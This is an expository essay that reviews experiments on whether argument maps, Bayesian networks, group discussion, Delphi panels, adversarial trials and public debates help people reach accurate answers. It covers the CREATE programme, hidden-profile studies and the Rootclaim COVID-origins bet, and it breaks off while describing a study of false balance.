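Intelligence reports are written arguments for readers who have to act on them. Bad ones can be disastrous, as were the reports on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tried to improve such reports through a programme called CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation), which ended in February 2020. Four university teams in the programme built software that let groups reason through a problem together.

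CREATE began with constrained reasoning problems. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman describe these in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* as problems that people can solve with the supplied material, common knowledge and reasonable assumptions. The problems have correct solutions, which real intelligence questions often lack for years.

One such problem concerns two groups of 100 people. In group A, 20% have a flying licence, and in group B, 60% do. Someone picked at random from all 200 people has no licence. How likely is this person to belong to group A? Group A has 80 people without a licence and group B has 40, so the answer is 80 out of 120, or about 67%.

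### BARD

Users of BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi), one of the CREATE systems, build a Bayesian network instead of an argument map. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one box to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second. The arrows can't form a loop. Each box has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the boxes that point to it. When a user enters evidence, the software updates the probabilities in the rest of the network.

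In *BARD*, Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020) give a training example about Sam, a swimmer who tests positive for steroids. One per cent of swimmers take steroids. The test catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 swimmers, 95 of the 100 who take steroids and 198 of the 9,900 who don't would test positive. The chance that Sam takes steroids is therefore 95 out of 293, or about 32%. When a second sample also tests positive, it rises to 96%.

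Sam's doctor then confirms that she was taking an approved medicine that makes honest swimmers test positive 10% of the time. This weakens both test results, and the probability falls to 49%. The rules require 98% for a ban, so Sam should keep competing.

An argument map could show the two results as reasons to think Sam cheated and the medicine as an objection to them, but not how strong the objection was. A Bayesian network does show this, which answers part of Alexander's complaint that diagrams present judgments of probability as though they were syllogisms. It can also account for a fact that changes the weight of evidence elsewhere in the diagram, which is hard for readers who judge each branch separately. But somebody has to supply all the numbers. Sam's problem provides them, whereas people who disagree about lockdowns would disagree about many of the numbers too.

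A BARD team works through six steps:

1. List the possible answers and the most relevant evidence.
2. Turn these into boxes, each with a set of possible states.
3. Draw arrows to show what affects what.
4. Enter the probabilities, either as percentages or as phrases such as "very likely", which stands for 80–95%.
5. Enter the evidence and see whether the results make sense.
6. Write a report, with help from a template and from sentences that the software generates from the network.

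The social rules borrow from the Delphi method. At each step the analysts first work alone, usually under pseudonyms, and can see others' attempts only after sharing their own. They can then discuss the attempts, copy parts of them, and go back to revise earlier steps. A facilitator combines the analysts' work into a group version, or adopts one analyst's work if it seems best.

IARPA planned to test all four systems itself, but so many of its largely unpaid volunteers dropped out that it stopped the experiment without usable data. The BARD team then ran a smaller experiment with better pay, reported in *Individuals vs. BARD*. The experimenters randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams that used BARD and 58 people to work alone with Google's office software. Those working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly. The three problems were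 spread over five weeks.

Markers scored the reports against a list of correct answers and of points that a good justification should include. They weren't told who wrote each report, although BARD's template could identify a report as BARD's. To check for bias, the experimenters disguised some BARD reports as individual ones and some individual reports as BARD ones, and detected no effect on the marks.

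BARD teams earned 41% of the available points, and individuals earned 17%. The teams led by 1.6 standard deviations of the individuals' scores on the first problem, 2.2 on the second and 1.4 on the third. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of teamwork. A team could submit its best member's report, and the best of several people would usually beat one person working alone, even without software. About half the participants in each condition had also dropped out by the final week.

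The same paper describes an experiment by Cruz and colleagues in which people worked alone, 29 with BARD and 30 with ordinary office software. The BARD users earned 48% of the points, against 32% for the others, a lead of 0.8 standard deviations. The lead was 1.4 standard deviations when only answers to the explicit questions were counted. Building a network therefore seems to help people get right answers as well as explain them, at least on problems that suit networks and come with all the probabilities.

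These were gains for the people who built the networks. The markers had the solutions, so their marks can't show whether a reader who didn't know the answer would have learned it from the report.

### SWARM and the quality of reports

The University of Melbourne's CREATE system, SWARM, has users write ordinary reports instead of drawing boxes. Each member of a group writes a report, then comments on and edits the others. Members also rate the reports from 0 to 100, and the report with the highest average rating becomes the template for the group's final version. In an interview with GCN (2017), van Gelder, who worked on the project, said that its main objective "is not rational consensus" and that the approach requires continuing disagreement. He would presumably object to the agreement test as much as Joyce does.

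*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on SWARM with reports they wrote using their organisations' usual methods. The SWARM reports were better reasoned by 1.37 standard deviations, roughly twice the gains from the mapping courses, though the figures measure different things. This is good evidence that SWARM helps professionals write better-reasoned reports, but a reader's judgment would improve only if those reports were also more accurate, or at least made their mistakes easier to spot.

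Rating the quality of reasoning is hard even for careful readers. American intelligence agencies have official standards for reports, such as describing sources, handling uncertainty and using clear logic. Marcoci and colleagues turned these standards into eight criteria and asked postgraduate students to apply them to SWARM reports on constrained problems. In the first experiment, the students had only a short time to study the criteria. Their agreement with one another was 0.29, where 1 is perfect, and their scores correlated with those of experienced evaluators at 0.29 as well.

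In the second experiment, different students first practised for 45 minutes by rating a sample report in small groups, and both figures rose to 0.61. That is encouraging, but this experiment used only 13 reports, so the figures are imprecise.

One criterion was that a report "makes accurate judgments and assessments". The scoring options were "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", with the most points for the last. This measures how definite a judgment is, so a firm statement that turned out to be false could earn full marks. Marcoci and colleagues point out that the official standards rest on the assumption that good reasoning leads to accurate judgment, and they left that assumption for a later study. Van Gelder notes in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019) that no independent gold standard exists for checking quality ratings of real intelligence reports.

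### Whether the better argument has the better answer

Researchers can test that assumption with constrained problems, because they know the answers. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, collected 279 written arguments from teams that had worked on puzzles in logic, probability, reading comprehension and identifying where photographs were taken. They showed 218 online workers a problem and two teams' arguments, and asked which team had justified its answer better. When one team's answer was more accurate than the other's, the workers chose that team's argument 62.2% of the time. People with expertise in judging reasoning did so 74.4% of the time.

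Random guessing would score 50%, so good arguments and right answers tend to go together. But the link is weak enough that a tool could make a report's reasoning look better without making its conclusion more likely to be true.

*Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, gives results for individual problems. On a probability question about flying licences, only 7% of the teams' answers were correct, and the experts favoured the more accurate argument 45% of the time. On a pattern-completion puzzle that nearly every team solved, they favoured it 93% of the time. But raters can also recognise right answers that are rare. Only 17% of answers correctly identified the source of a document, yet the online workers favoured the more accurate argument 77% of the time. Perhaps the source is hard to find but easy to recognise once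 found. Many public controversies are more like the flying-licence question, because a reader can't confirm the answer at a glance.

These raters were closer to neutral observers than anyone else in the CREATE studies. They had no side to defend and didn't know how accurate each answer was. But the experimenters asked them which answer was better justified rather than which was right, and didn't vary the format of the arguments. The experiment therefore measures how well people recognise good arguments without a tool, which would be a useful baseline for testing one.

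A technique can also improve the process of reasoning without improving the result. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts lay out rival explanations and the evidence in a grid. Analysts trained in the technique were better at assessing how useful each piece of information was, but their judgments were slightly less accurate than those of analysts without the training, who used whatever method they liked. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then combining them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

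Such failures may occur because splitting a hard judgment into many easier ones creates more places to make a mistake, an explanation Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman take from earlier critics. Argument maps carry the same risk. BARD avoids part of it by using software for the final calculation, but a missing box or a wrong probability would still give a wrong answer.

### Maps drawn by language models

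A language model can draft a map from a pile of documents far more quickly and cheaply than the Society Library's researchers can, which would matter a great deal to a council that votes the next day. Experiments also become easier, because researchers can produce maps for hundreds of questions instead of one.

Gabriel Freedman and colleagues tried a method of this kind in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2025). A model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and can add arguments for and against each of those. It gives every argument a strength, and a fixed formula combines the strengths into a verdict. On claims with known answers, the method was about as accurate as asking a model in more ordinary ways. Its advantage is that a person can see which argument produced the verdict, dispute that argument, and watch the verdict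 change. But the experiment scored the models' own verdicts, so it doesn't show whether people who read these small maps judge the claims better.

The story questions used in research on AI debate would suit an experiment on human readers. A model could read a story and map the case for each of two possible answers to a question about it, and researchers could compare judges who read the map with judges who read the same material as prose. None of Dwyer's experiments, the mapping courses or the CREATE studies included such an experiment.

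If a language model draws the maps, such an experiment would need extra comparisons, because the model's answer may be right and the map may reveal it, for instance through stronger arguments for one side. A third group should see only the model's answer, and some of the maps should come from a model told to favour the wrong answer. The researchers should also plant a few errors, such as attaching an objection to the wrong claim or leaving out a strong argument, and count how often readers notice. If readers trust a flawed map more than flawed prose because it looks more orderly, maps could make their judgments less accurate, even if error-free maps improve them.

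## Group discussion scored against known answers

Most people argue without software or diagrams, by talking in a group until they settle on an answer. Psychologists have scored many such groups on both the quality of their answers and whether the members agreed. The two scores sometimes rise together and sometimes move in opposite directions.

### One minute of talk

The psychologist Tom Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment that Joaquin Navajas and colleagues published in 2018. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, they asked an audience of 5,180 people to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

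Averaging the first guesses worked well for some questions. The average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344 metres, close to the true height of 324, because high and low guesses largely cancelled out. But the average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, and there were 134. Most people probably counted only the famous ones, and averaging can't remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

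Navajas and colleagues analysed the 280 groups with complete answer sheets (1,400 people). The average of four groups' agreed answers had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 first guesses. People's answers to the questions they hadn't discussed barely improved, so having a second chance to think doesn't explain the difference. The groups also did better than seven simple ways of combining their members' guesses, such as taking the median or copying the most confident person. In a smaller laboratory version, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

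Within each group, the minute of discussion brought members' private answers closer to one another and to the truth, so it would pass both the agreement test and the accuracy test. The groups moved further apart from one another, however, and this also helped, because averaging the revised answers of five people from five different groups gave a better estimate than averaging those of five people from the same group. If the organisers had kept the whole audience talking until everyone agreed, they would probably have lost this benefit.

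### Breaking a question into parts

In a 2025 follow-up, Barrera-Lemarchand, Navajas and colleagues studied what the better groups did. The discussions took place in online chatrooms, so the researchers had a full record of each one. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes two ways a group can estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower. Its members can compare their guesses and settle on something in the middle, or they can estimate how many storeys a building of that height would have and how tall a storey is, then multiply. For example, 100 storeys of 3 metres each gives 300 metres. The researchers call the second method collective Fermi estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who estimated the power of the first nuclear test from how far the blast carried a piece of paper.

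In the first study, groups that relied more on this method made smaller errors, but perhaps better groups just chose it more often. The second study tested the method directly, with 240 people in groups of four. Half of the groups watched a short video telling them to share their initial estimates, and the other half watched one telling them to divide the problem into smaller ones. The second half made smaller errors, with an effect size of 0.26:

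d = (average error without the method − average error with it) ÷ standard deviation of the errors

The standard deviation measures how much errors typically vary from group to group. Suppose groups without the method are wrong by 50 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. An effect size of 0.26 means groups with the method are wrong by about 45 metres on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, a random group that uses the method will have a smaller error than a random group that doesn't about 57% of the time.

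This advantage is small, and the study had only 30 groups in each condition. With one score per group, an experimenter would need more than 200 groups per condition to detect an effect of this size reliably. Stafford also thinks the study had too few groups, though he trusts the laboratory and notes that it published its analysis plans in advance.

In the third study, groups that used the method together gave more accurate answers than the average of the answers people gave when using it alone. Group members may have corrected one another's choice of parts as well as the numbers. But breaking a question into parts doesn't always help, and it didn't help the intelligence analysts who laid out rival explanations in a grid. It probably works best when people know more about the parts than about the whole. Most people have a fair idea of how tall a storey is, but a council deciding on a nuclear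 plant may find the chance of an earthquake as hard to judge as the plant's overall safety.

### When everyone holds the same misleading facts

In a hidden profile, the facts that a group holds between them favour one option, but the facts that each member holds favour another. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example with eleven equally convincing facts. Suppose that these facts are about whether to keep a power plant open. Seven of them (K1 to K7) favour keeping it and four (C1 to C4) favour closing it. Three council members know the following:

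| Member | Facts for keeping the plant | Facts for closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | K1, K2, K3 | C1, C2, C3, C4 |
| Ben | K1, K4, K5 | C1, C2, C3, C4 |
| Cara | K1, K6, K7 | C1, C2, C3, C4 |

Each member counts four facts for closing the plant and three for keeping it, so all three agree on closing it before anyone speaks. Yet between them they have seven facts for keeping it and only four for closing it. If each of them mentioned just one fact that the others didn't know, everyone would count five facts for keeping the plant and four for closing it.

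A theoretical paper, *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds*, calls one cause of such mistakes "overcounting widespread evidence". The three members' counts add up to twelve for closing the plant and nine for keeping it, because all three members count every fact for closing it, while six of the facts for keeping it are each counted by only one member. Discussion usually reduces this problem, but the paper identifies four kinds of case in which discussion makes it worse and the majority less likely to be right.

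Stasser and Titus tested real groups with a choice between three imaginary candidates for student president. Each candidate had four bad points, but Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. In some groups of four, every member read everything. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of A's good points, though the group together had all eight. The experimenters told everyone that other members might have different information.

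When everyone had read everything, 83% of groups chose candidate A, but only 18% did when the members had to pool what they knew. Discussion even strengthened the mistake in the version that most favoured candidate B, where B's support among individual members rose from 61% to 75% and A's fell from 25% to 20%. Only one of the 57 groups in the experiment failed to reach a decision, so an experimenter who looked only at agreement would have noticed nothing wrong.

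One cause is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Members also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer. After discussion, members of the groups that had to pool facts remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read. They did not remember significantly more of the bad points that they could have learned from one another.

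According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task*, a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu and colleagues found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than when every member had all the information. The experimenters hand out the facts so as to mislead people, so the result doesn't mean that most committees choose badly. The experiments test how well groups use what their members know. Stasser and Titus point out that "best" here means the option favoured by the group's information, which may not be the correct one.

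Early disagreement may help a group find the right answer. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, reports on 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right answer, while groups that began with some dissent did better. Stasser and Titus, however, found no sign of this benefit when members started out divided between the two weaker candidates. A tool that brought people to agreement before they had exchanged their facts would remove any protection that early dissent provides.

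### More confident, more satisfied and no more accurate

In 1995, Chip Heath and Rich Gonzalez asked people to predict the results of sports matches, discuss their predictions with others and then make a final prediction alone. The discussions made people more confident but no more accurate. If someone is right 60% of the time and their confidence rises from 65% to 75%, their overconfidence rises from 5 points to 15. Heath and Gonzalez suggested that people gain confidence from explaining their choice, not from what they hear. They supported this by showing that people also became more confident when they prepared a case for their own position without talking to anyone.

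Agreement can add to this false confidence. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) warn that people who share a bias may become more confident in the biased answer because they appear to agree.

In a 1986 experiment on business strategy, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways of running a discussion. In the consensus format, members talked until they found a recommendation they could all accept. In devil's advocacy, one half of the group made a proposal and the other half attacked it. In dialectical inquiry, the second half also had to build a rival proposal from opposite assumptions. Both adversarial formats led to better recommendations than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more accepting of their group's decision and more willing to work together again.

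Consensus ranked highest of the three formats on members' acceptance but lowest on the quality of the recommendations, which had to be rated because a business strategy has no known answer. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports a similar trade-off on a task that did have a best solution. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. According to the paper, the gain in quality may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger.

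Other evidence is less favourable to assigned opponents. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had groups use an advocacy procedure repeatedly, but practice did not significantly improve their decisions. In *Improving deliberation*, Collins calls the research on devil's advocates mixed and asks whether people discount objections that the speaker doesn't believe. An onlooker who doesn't know the role was assigned might take the same objections more seriously.

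### Delphi and when to stop

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, is meant to keep the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Panellists answer a question anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, such as the median, sometimes with the panellists' reasons. The panellists then answer again, and this may repeat for several rounds. The facilitator usually averages the final answers.

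Some facilitators stop when the panellists reach a consensus, and others when the answers stop changing. Suppose five engineers estimate the chance that a reactor will need a major repair within ten years, and they answer 20%, 20%, 25%, 60% and 60% in both of two successive rounds. A facilitator waiting for the answers to settle would stop there and could report the split. One waiting for consensus would keep asking, and the two engineers at 60% might give in just to finish, even if they are the only ones who know about a cracked pipe.

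Collins reports that a 2001 review by Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of separate individuals' answers in 12 of 14 studies. This is evidence that exchanging anonymous answers over several rounds helps. It doesn't show that waiting for consensus helps, because a panel could improve in the second round and gain nothing from later rounds.

Collins also relays an experiment in which Janet Sniezek asked students to forecast a campus shop's sales. Each group's members first made separate forecasts, and Sniezek measured how far each technique reduced the error of their average:

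| Technique | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| The group picks its best member, who makes the forecast | 7.5% |
| Delphi, continued until consensus | 2.3% |
| The group lists reasons why the average could be too high or too low | 1.3% |
| The group talks until it agrees | 0.8% |

In Sniezek's experiment, open discussion aimed at agreement helped least. The best members' own first forecasts would have reduced the error by 11.6%. The members the groups picked tended to move their forecasts towards the group average after the discussion, which raised their error by 8.5%. But Sniezek tested only four groups of five students on a single task, so the ranking could easily change in a larger experiment.

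### What deliberative polls measure

In a deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a day or more discussing an issue. Participants read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts who disagree with each other. They are not asked to reach agreement, and at the end they fill in the same survey again in private.

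The main result is the change in opinion. If 45% of participants want to keep a nuclear plant open beforehand and 60% do afterwards, the organisers take 60% as an estimate of what the public would think with time and information to consider the question. Many of these surveys also include factual questions, such as how much of a region's electricity comes from nuclear power. These have known answers, so they can show whether participants learned something. But people can learn the facts about electricity and still be wrong about whether the plant should close, and the poll can't detect that.

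Delaware Public Media suggests that the Buenos Aires results make deliberative polling look promising, but notes that the experiment covered only general knowledge. Participants in a deliberative poll start out much like neutral observers and mostly listen while experts argue. They then spend hours arguing with one another, so the organisers can't tell how much of the change in their answers comes from listening to the experts.

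### Letting outsiders read the discussion

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers score the same people who take part in the discussion. The results may not apply to a council member who reads the minutes. Speakers may learn by having to explain themselves, which a reader doesn't do, but a reader has no earlier position to defend.

Researchers could find out by having outsiders answer the same question before and after reading a group's transcript. They would also record how far the group's members agreed, and remove the group's final answer from the transcript so that readers couldn't score well by copying it. For comparison, other outsiders would see only the final answer, or a plain list of all the facts the members had at the start. The chatroom records from the Fermi study would be suitable for this.

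Such an experiment could use a hidden profile to separate two effects. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara mention K1, all four closing facts and only one of the other keeping facts. Someone who reads the transcript sees four facts for closing the plant and two for keeping it, which is even more misleading than what each member knew at the start. If all eleven facts come up, the reader may do better than the members, because the reader didn't start out wanting to close the plant.

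In related research on judges and advisers, a person (the "judge") makes an estimate, receives advice from others, usually in writing, and can then revise the estimate. Bolger and colleagues used this design to study forecasts, varying how many people's opinions the judges saw. They looked for "virtuous" changes of opinion, which made the forecast more accurate. The number of opinions affected how often judges changed their minds but not how much their forecasts improved, which is a good reason not to count changed minds as learning. The judges did not see the advisers argue live, though.

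In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants received their own information about several job candidates, then read a record of a group discussion in which every fact came up. Most participants whose own information had been misleading still failed to identify the best candidate. A second experiment found that this was because they gave more weight to facts that supported their first choice. Faulmüller's follow-up, *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, estimates that almost half of groups would fail for this reason even if their members exchanged all their information.

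Those readers took no part in the discussion, but they had already formed a preference from one-sided facts, much as a debater does. The result is therefore better evidence about observers who already favor one side than about observers who don't.

Repetition can mislead even people who start with no preference. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played 84 people a recording in which three flatmates described four applicants for a room. The strongest applicant had six good points and two bad ones, and a weaker one had three of each. When other participants judged the same points without repetitions, they gave the strongest applicant about 60 out of 100 and the weaker one 46. But the recording repeated the weaker applicant's good points and the strongest applicant's bad ones, and listeners rated the two about equally, at 56 and 55. Listeners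 who had been told to ignore repetitions rated the weaker applicant higher, by 60 to 55. In a second experiment the strongest applicant stayed ahead, but by less than half of the original margin.

Group members tend to repeat the facts they all know, so a full transcript could mislead a reader in the same way. An argument map or a list that gives each point once might prevent this. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* offers some support, since people who listed and organised all the information about the options in a hidden profile were more likely to identify the best and worst ones. But they organised the information themselves, like the students on the mapping courses, instead of reading a finished list.

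## Trials, candidate debates and public contests decided by onlookers

The groups in those studies argued and then decided for themselves, but in a trial, an election debate or a public contest, the listeners decide. Success therefore depends on whether the judge, jury or voters end up closer to the truth.

### Partisan and impartial lawyers

In an adversarial trial, the usual kind in England and the United States, each side calls its own witnesses and cross-examines the other side's, while the judge or jury mostly listens. In an inquisitorial trial, common in continental Europe, the judge does most of the questioning. According to Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, the judge reads a file on the case beforehand, asks each witness to say what they know, and then questions them. The two parties can add their own questions only after the judge has finished.

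Researchers can't find out which system is more accurate by counting mistakes in real trials because, as Damaska points out, they have no independent way to establish what happened. They can stage trials in which they know the facts, but even then only part of the verdict has a known answer. In a staged trial over a fatal car crash, for example, they would know how fast the driver was going, but whether the driver was careless enough to be guilty depends on a legal standard.

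The best-known staged trials come from the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who worked at the University of North Carolina in the 1970s. In their first experiment, published with Allan Lind in 1972, they led some participants to expect a guilty defendant before presenting the evidence. This expectation affected verdicts less when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one impartial person did. The experiment measured how well each format counteracted prejudice, not how often it produced a correct verdict.

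Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) next studied the lawyers in the two systems. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, they had 104 law students investigate a case in which a man stabbed a friend during a tavern fight and claimed self-defence. The students bought facts from the experimenters, at a price that rose with each purchase, and then chose which ones to pass on to the court. Partisan students earned more if their client won. The experimenters told impartial students to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and paid them the same whatever the verdict. They also controlled how many of each student's facts favoured that student's side.

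| Facts favouring the student's side | Facts bought by partisans facing partisans | Facts bought by impartial students facing impartial students |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Partisan students worked harder than impartial ones only when the evidence was against them. The other differences between the groups could have been chance. In a lopsided case, where one lawyer finds 25% of the facts favourable and the other finds 75%, two partisans would buy 44.5 facts between them and two impartial lawyers would buy 42.5. The adversarial system hardly increased total investigation, but it moved effort to the weaker side.

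This changes what the judge hears. Impartial students passed on nearly the same mix of facts as they had found, while partisans left out almost everything that hurt their client. If each partisan in the lopsided case presented all of their favourable facts and nothing else, the weaker side would present about 7 facts (25% of 27.5) and the stronger side about 13 (75% of 17). The weaker side would then supply 35% of what the judge hears, although only 25% of the available facts support it. The extra digging could uncover the one fact that clears an innocent defendant, but it could also make a weak case look stronger than it is. Lind and colleagues measured what lawyers would send to the court rather than verdicts, so their experiment can't show which effect matters more. It also didn't include the active judge whom Damaska describes.

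Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) came closer to testing whether the decision-maker finds the truth. They staged disputes that depended on a fact one party knew and wanted to conceal. Inquisitorial questioning revealed the fact more often than adversarial questioning when the opponent knew nothing about it, but less often when the opponent had a clue. Opponents who do not know roughly where to look may waste their questions. The finding fits Davis's example of a defence team that finds evidence the prosecution never hears about.

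A judge can also reach the right verdict when the fact stays hidden, for instance by treating a party's silence as suspicious, as the sceptical buyer does in Milgrom and Roberts' model. How often a procedure reveals facts is therefore an imperfect measure of how often its verdicts are right. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) analysed the decisions in such disputes separately.

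People can feel fairly treated by a court that gets the facts wrong. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) reports that people in experiments invariably prefer adversarial procedures when given a choice, whichever system their own country uses. They may like controlling their own case, and people more readily obey a court they regard as fair. But *A Theory of Procedure* (Thibaut and Walker, 1978) recommends adversarial procedure for dividing things justly between people with opposing interests, and a procedure run by the decision-maker for finding out what is true.

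Trials are also a poor way to get opposing advocates to agree. According to *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), representing one side of a case shifts lawyers' own view towards that side, much as competitive debaters come to believe in the side they are assigned.

### Candidate debates in Sierra Leone

Voters, like jurors, listen to rivals who have no hope of converting each other. In *Debates*, Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster (2018) measured what voters learn. Before Sierra Leone's 2012 parliamentary election, a media organisation hosted and filmed debates between the candidates in 14 constituencies. The researchers randomly chose which of 224 polling centres would hold a public screening of the local debate during the last five weeks of the campaign, then surveyed people who had just voted.

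| | No screening | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who knew roughly how much development money each member of parliament controls | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Voters who knew the top spending priority of the candidate from one of the two main parties | 14% | 29% |
| Voters whose own top priority matched that of the candidate they chose | 42.5% | 51.5% |
| Vote share of the candidate who debated best | 62% | 65.5% |

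The questions in the first two rows have known answers. The screenings made voters more accurate, and the improvement was still there one to five weeks later. Even so, most voters couldn't answer either question.

The third row is harder to interpret. Some voters may have used the debate to choose better, switching to a candidate who shared their priorities, while others may have only adopted the priorities of a candidate they already liked. The researchers had hoped to separate the two explanations but couldn't, because they hadn't asked voters in the comparison areas for their views before the screenings.

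For the fourth row, a panel of 25 people from government and civil society watched the videos and scored the candidates' answers. Audiences picked the same winner as this panel in 10 of the 14 debates. This makes it less likely that voters responded only to charm, but the best debater won't necessarily do the job best. Candidates also visited the places with screenings more often and handed out more gifts there, which may explain some of the change in votes.

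A second experiment avoided this problem by showing videos to individual voters on tablets. Some heard a journalistic report on the candidates' policies and qualifications, others saw clips of the candidates chatting about themselves, and a third group watched the whole debate. All three videos changed what voters thought of the candidates, but only the full debate changed votes and brought voters closer to their candidate on policy. The effects were smaller than those of the public screenings. A full debate contains both policy and personality, so its advantage may come from that combination rather than from the rivals answering the same questions side by side.

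The debates may have had another benefit that neither test would detect. Bidwell and colleagues had chosen the 14 constituencies at random from a list of 28, and followed all 28 winners through their first year in office. The winners who had debated spent about two and a half times as much of their development money on projects the researchers could verify as the winners who had not. Nearly all the candidates had promised on camera to spend money on such projects. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the study followed only 28 politicians.

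Televised debates in other countries seem to matter much less. Le Pennec and Pons (2023), in *How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, used surveys from 62 elections in ten countries, with 253,000 observations, to compare how people intended to vote with how they later said they had voted. Between 17% and 29% of voters made up their minds in the two months before the election. If debates helped them decide, people interviewed just after a debate should have been more likely to stick to their stated choice than people interviewed just before it. Across 56 debates, they found no such effect. They suggest that voters get more from the media, activists and other citizens over the course of the campaign.

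The two results are compatible. In Sierra Leone, fewer than 10% of people owned a television and only a quarter of voters could name a single duty of a member of parliament, so voters learned a great deal from a filmed debate. A voter who has followed months of news coverage has less left to learn. The studies also measured different things. Someone can learn a lot from a debate and still vote as planned, in which case the surveys on vote choice would record no effect.

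### A $100,000 argument about COVID-19

In 2024 two judges settled a bet about the origin of COVID-19. One side was Rootclaim, an organisation that estimates the probability of disputed events by assigning numbers to each piece of evidence and combining them. Its founder, Saar Wilf, had concluded that the virus escaped from a laboratory. He had offered to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions. If the truth wasn't going to emerge on its own, he would debate any challenger on video before judges both sides accepted.

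Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* recounts how Peter Miller, a little-known commenter on Alexander's blog, took the bet. Miller argued that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people (zoonosis). After three long debate sessions, both judges decided for Miller.

Wilf (2024) did not change his mind. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, he blamed how the judges handled the numbers. He wrote that Rootclaim had tried to be generous to the other side and avoided extreme probabilities, while Miller had offered extreme ones. He said that when the judges couldn't tell who was right about a piece of evidence, they settled on a number in between.

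An invented example shows how this could reward exaggeration. Suppose Rootclaim says one piece of evidence is 10 times more likely if the virus came from a laboratory, and Miller says it favours neither side. Miller says a second piece is 10,000 times more likely if the virus came from animals, and Rootclaim says it favours neither side. A judge who starts at even odds and takes the geometric mean of the two estimates for each piece will count the first as a factor of about 3 for the laboratory and the second as a factor of 100 for animals. The judge ends up at about 32 to 1 for animals, even if both debaters argued equally well.

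That is a real weakness in any format where debaters supply their own probabilities. It may not have decided this contest, though, since the judges may simply have found Miller's arguments better. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* adds that Miller hadn't meant his most extreme odds seriously, and that Wilf later wrote another reply to the case for zoonosis.

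The contest failed the agreement test, because the loser remained as convinced as before despite a large stake, a well-prepared opponent and two adverse verdicts. The accuracy test can't be applied, because nobody has independently established where the virus came from. The verdicts show which case persuaded the judges, but it would be circular to treat them as proof of zoonosis and then credit the debate with finding the right answer.

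Even if conclusive evidence settled the question, we would learn little about how well the format works. A judge who tossed a coin would be right about half the time, and the two judges heard the same arguments, so two correct verdicts wouldn't count as two independent successes. A proper test would need dozens of such contests on questions with known answers, which would be expensive and slow at this scale. When Wilf accepted a similar bet with Steve Kirsch, an opponent of vaccines, the two sides spent a year just trying to agree on judges.

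### One expert for each side

The COVID-19 contest gave each side an equal chance to make its case. When nearly all the evidence favours one side, equal treatment can mislead an audience, which is called false balance. For example, journalists create false balance when they invite one climate scientist and one person who denies that humans are warming the planet.

The obvious remedy is to tell the audience how many experts are on each side. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether this works, using real surveys of a panel of economists. Each of the 393 participants in the analysis saw one statement and the exact percentage of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed.

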